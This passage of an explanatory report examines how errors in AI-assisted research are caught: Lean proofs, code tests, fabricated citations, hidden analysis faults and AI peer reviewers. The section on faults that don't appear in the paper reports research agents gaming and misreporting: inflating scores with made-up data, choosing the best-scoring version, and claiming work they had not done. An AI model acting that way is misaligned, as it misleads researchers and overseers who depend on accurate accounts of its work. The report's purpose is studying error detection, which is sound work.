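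Many legal questions have no agreed right answer. Even whether a case supports a claim can be debatable. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the Princeton team's labels for misstated holdings, the two experts agreed on 95% and found the rest borderline. Whether a novel argument should succeed is much more contested, and no later event settles it. A model can't be calibrated on such questions in the usual sense, because nobody can count how often its answers were right.

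A model can also be calibrated on what a court will decide, a forecast that lawyers need. Suppose a client could win $500,000 at a trial that would cost $50,000, and the other side offers $200,000 to settle. With a 60% chance of winning, going to trial is worth $250,000 on average, and the client should refuse the offer. With a 40% chance, it is worth $150,000, and the client should accept. But most of the evidence for calibration would come from cases that went to judgment, and cases that settle may differ. A forecast also doesn't determine which argument the lawyer should make, because an argument with a 30% chance may still be the client's best.

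A model that abstained on every contested question would leave unanswered many of the questions clients pay lawyers to think about. Explaining both sides, with the authorities for each, would be more helpful, though the lawyer would still have to judge which argument is stronger.

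## How well researchers catch AI errors

Research includes some of the easiest answers to check and some of the hardest. Software can check every step of a formal proof in a few hours, but scientists may not learn for years whether a hypothesis was right.

| Task | A typical error | Who can find it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The proof is valid, but the theorem isn't the one the author meant | Software checks the proof, and an expert reads the theorem | Before publication |
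| Code with tests | The program passes its tests but mishandles other data | Anyone who runs it on data with a known answer | Before publication |
| Literature review | A reference doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | Software for the first, a reader for the second | Before publication |
| Data analysis | The author tried many analyses and reported the best | Someone with the code and a log of every run | Only if the records survive |
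| Choice of hypothesis | A plausible idea is false | Other laboratories, by repeating the work | Months or years later |

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, it works as follows:

1. The author writes the theorem as code, using definitions from a library or adding new ones.
2. The author, who may be a person or an AI model, writes the proof as code too, and Lean expands it into elementary logical steps.
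3. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. It rejects the proof if even one step fails.

A fluent but wrong proof fails the check, because Lean's kernel applies fixed rules and doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. The kernel can have bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions one. But the bigger risk is in the first step, because Lean can't check whether the theorem matches what its author meant.

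Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. If the theorem's conditions contradict each other, nothing can satisfy them, and Lean will accept a trivial proof.

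OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform shows how much a careful formal proof can settle. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and the standard method takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the minimum is about *N*√(log *N*). In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Maier (2026) describes the Lean version of the theorem as short and readable. That version defines an operation as a weighted sum of two earlier values and counts the fewest operations that give the exact result. A blogger rebuilt the proof on a personal computer in about four hours and found no gaps or added axioms. The check also failed, as it should, when the blogger changed the theorem slightly.

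People still have to work out what the theorem covers. OpenAI didn't formalise the paper's corollary about multiplying polynomials. The theorem counts only arithmetic operations, not the time spent moving data, which dominates in real software. The saving is at most a factor of √(log *N*), which Maier puts at four or five for a million samples, and constant factors could cancel it. Lean can't catch the mistake of an engineer who expects the theorem to make MRI scans faster.

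Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 results came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a counterexample checked in Lean. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the accompanying papers go further and claim infinitely many such counterexamples.

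Some theorems are also hard to read. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that the proof worked. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that writing formal proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. Now that AI writes them, reading the theorem may become the slowest part of checking them.

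For formal proofs, a mathematician needs errors to be detectable and little else, whether or not the model was confident or its reasoning trace was faithful. Confidence would help more with the unformalised papers, three of which were retracted because of a sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in OpenAI's repository that some unformalised results "could have issues". A calibrated probability that each paper is correct would help mathematicians decide which papers to check first.

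### Code that runs

A test runs a program on an input with a known answer and checks whether the output matches, so it covers only the cases that someone thought of. Suppose a model writes a script that records missing blood-pressure readings as zero. The script passes every test that uses complete records, but then makes a drug look effective because more treated than untreated patients missed their appointments. A colleague could find the error in minutes by running the script on made-up data in which the drug has no effect and some readings are missing.

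Published code often fails the simpler check of reproducing the published results. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, a Chinese news report by 程 (2026), describes an audit of papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 92 papers that each made at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims for only 34 papers, and more than 80% for only eight. One paper's selling point was training just 0.77% of a model's parameters, but its authors had trained 6.31% of the parameters in the model they released.

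Many of the other failures had mundane causes, such as missing files or outdated software, so they don't show that the results were wrong. A script can also rerun successfully and still be wrong, as the blood-pressure script would, giving the same wrong answer every time.

### Invented references in journals

Anyone can check whether a reference exists by looking it up, and software can do it for a whole journal. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. The team's software compared 97.1 million references with the records of the works cited, then searched four databases for any that didn't match. It found 4,046 references to works that don't exist, spread over 2,810 papers.

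In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that 91% of the software's flags were right, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many invented references the software missed, and they left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, so the true rate is probably higher. The audit also couldn't determine the cause, as Practical Neurology notes in its summary. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) may account for some of the rise.

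Editors and reviewers don't always make even easy checks, and publishers don't always correct errors that are found later. University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, all of which had passed peer review. In one of them, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Some of the invented references had already spread to other papers, including systematic reviews that inform patient care.

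Links to sources are the natural safeguard for a literature review, and a journal could reject any manuscript whose reference links don't work. As with legal citations, this check wouldn't catch sources that the review misreports or omits.

### Faults that don't appear in the paper

Some faults in a data analysis don't show in the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

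- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four test datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time, but 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset.
- **Peeking at test data.** The researchers made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so that an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of 20 runs, after using part of the data or making up its own. The final papers sometimes didn't disclose this.
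- **Misusing metrics.** Neither system seemed to pick whichever measure flattered its results, but the order of the measures in the instructions affected the choice.
- **Reporting only the best result.** Each system chose among five versions of a project. When the researchers swapped the test scores so that the worst version in training had the best one, The AI Scientist v2 chose that version 49% of the time, up from 0%.

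The last fault is the most serious, because a method chosen for its test score will usually do worse on new data. Someone who read only the paper would see one good result, but not the four that the system had discarded.

To find out what a reviewer would need, the researchers gave an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each fault. Half contained the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

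| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Peeking at test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best result | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The paper alone gave the auditor, a small 2025 model, almost no help in finding faults. No human reviewers took part. An expert might notice more than the model did, but couldn't learn from the paper about runs it never mentions. Even with logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If ten of every 100 projects had a fault, it would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the 90 sound ones.

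Both research systems are now out of date, but newer agents have similar problems. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine leading agents each write 15 follow-up papers to recent work in physics, chemistry and computing. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra judged each paper against a list of criteria, such as whether the method matched the code, and failed any paper that missed one. Some of the 114 may have had only a small discrepancy.

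For data analysis, then, a research group mainly needs traceability, which means having software record every run. A reasoning trace is a poor substitute for that record because the model writes it and can leave things out.

### Choosing what to study

A false hypothesis may contain no mistake that a reader could find. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their experiments detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly support 5% of the false ones. They will publish 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings will be false even though every analysis is correct. If an AI model suggests 1,000 hypotheses of which only 2% are true, the same experiments will produce 16 true findings and 49 false ones, so 75% will be false.

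Repeating the experiments is the remedy. A second round with the same error rates would leave about 64 true findings and two false ones in the first case, and 13 true and two false in the second. But this could take years, and few groups have the resources to repeat everything.

Calibrated probabilities are most useful for new research ideas, because researchers have to act on these before anyone can check them. A laboratory with money for ten experiments could choose which ideas to test by considering how likely each is to be true and how much it would matter. Traceable reasoning would help a scientist spot an idea that conflicts with something they know. Abstention is less useful, since a model that gave no answer whenever it was unsure would suggest hardly any new ideas.

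Calibration is also hardest to measure here, because results arrive slowly. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists at US national laboratories set conditions that a worthwhile follow-up to their own work had to meet, and none of the agents' 135 papers met them all. The conditions applied to whole papers, so this result doesn't show how good the agents' ideas were.

### Can AI do the checking?

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%.

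At that precision, a reader has to check about 16 flags to find one real error, which would take five and a half hours if each flag takes 20 minutes. Over the whole benchmark, o3 would raise about 315 flags. A reader would spend 105 hours checking them and would find 19 errors and miss 72. In the loss formula for detectable errors, this time adds to the checking term. At 90% precision, finding a real error would take 22 minutes.

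The model's confidence didn't help readers choose which flagged issues to check, because it was low for nearly all of them. Running a model again didn't help much either, since it rarely found the same errors twice. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, explain why repeated runs leave readers with so much to check. If each run raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, a reader must go through about 100 issues to find one.

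SPOT probably made o3 look worse than it was, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that wasn't on their list of errors as false. Published papers may well contain errors missing from that list, though Son and colleagues thought the models were very unlikely to have found any.

Newer systems find far more errors. Google's tool divides a paper into sections, checks each in depth, and combines the reports. It found 26 of 29 SPOT errors in mathematics and computer science, while Gemini 3.1 Pro without the tool found 16. Jayaram and colleagues used more lenient grading than SPOT and did not report precision. Among survey respondents who had used the tool before submitting to ICML, 35% said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix, but only 65% found its comments mostly or entirely factual.

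Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that, on papers evaluating public policies, recall in detecting errors rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% is for Codex 5.6 Sol on papers with a single error. They measured precision on an older model, so they give no matching figure for Codex 5.6 Sol's false alarms. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%.

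Other tests from late 2026 are less flattering. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and compared 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical. These are the shares of errors that three of them found in astrophysics papers:

| | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
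| Claude Code with detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |

Claude Code did best on numerical errors because it could write and run its own checks. Skepthical did best on citation errors because it had to retrieve and read the cited papers. Misreported sources were still the hardest errors to find, which is a concern for anyone who relies on AI to write or check a literature review. On machine-learning papers, several systems found more than half of the citation errors without retrieving the cited papers, probably because their training data included that literature.

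Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the unaltered papers. This is a large improvement on SPOT, though part of the improvement comes from judging whether each flag was correct. AI models did most of the judging and may have accepted some false alarms that a specialist would have rejected.

AI systems are still weak at catching errors of omission. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up when a reader combines several systems.

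Outside benchmarks, how well AI helps researchers catch errors seems to depend on who reviews the errors it flags. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in areas of mathematics that the author knows well. The AI flagged five papers, including one of the author's own, and all five errors were real. By contrast, in *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) examines a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. An astrophysicist looked at a few of them and quickly found that some weren't errors. If each one took an expert an hour to check, checking all 872 would take about five months of full-time work.

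### When output outgrows the time to check it

Suppose a research group can spend 100 hours a month checking AI-written analyses, 10% of which contain an error. Each check takes five hours and catches 80% of errors.

| Analyses per month | Checked | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

Five times the output leads to 21 times as many missed errors, because once the group runs out of time, it catches no more errors and misses every one in the extra work.

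Scientific conferences are already under this kind of pressure. Jayaram and colleagues count 45,354 submissions to three leading AI conferences in 2025 and estimate 73,883 for 2026. They also cite a finding that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for one of these conferences, against its rules.

Confidence scores are useful mainly when a group can't check all its analyses, because they help it choose which ones to check. Suppose it can check only 20 of 100. With scores as informative as the best probe in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' comparison, the 20 least confident analyses would contain about 39% of the errors, so the group would catch 3.1 errors on average instead of the 1.6 it would catch by choosing at random. If it instead halved the time per check, for example by requiring clean code and complete logs, it could check 40 analyses chosen at random and catch about as many errors (3.2).

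Software can look up references, rerun code and verify formal proofs with almost no human time, so a group can run these checks on everything. People are then free to judge whether a theorem matches what its author meant or whether a study was worth doing. But if a checker raises many false alarms, reviewing them takes up the time it was supposed to save.

The group could also cut its output to 20 analyses a month. It would then miss only 0.4 errors a month, but it would give up the other 80 analyses, about 72 of which would have had no errors.
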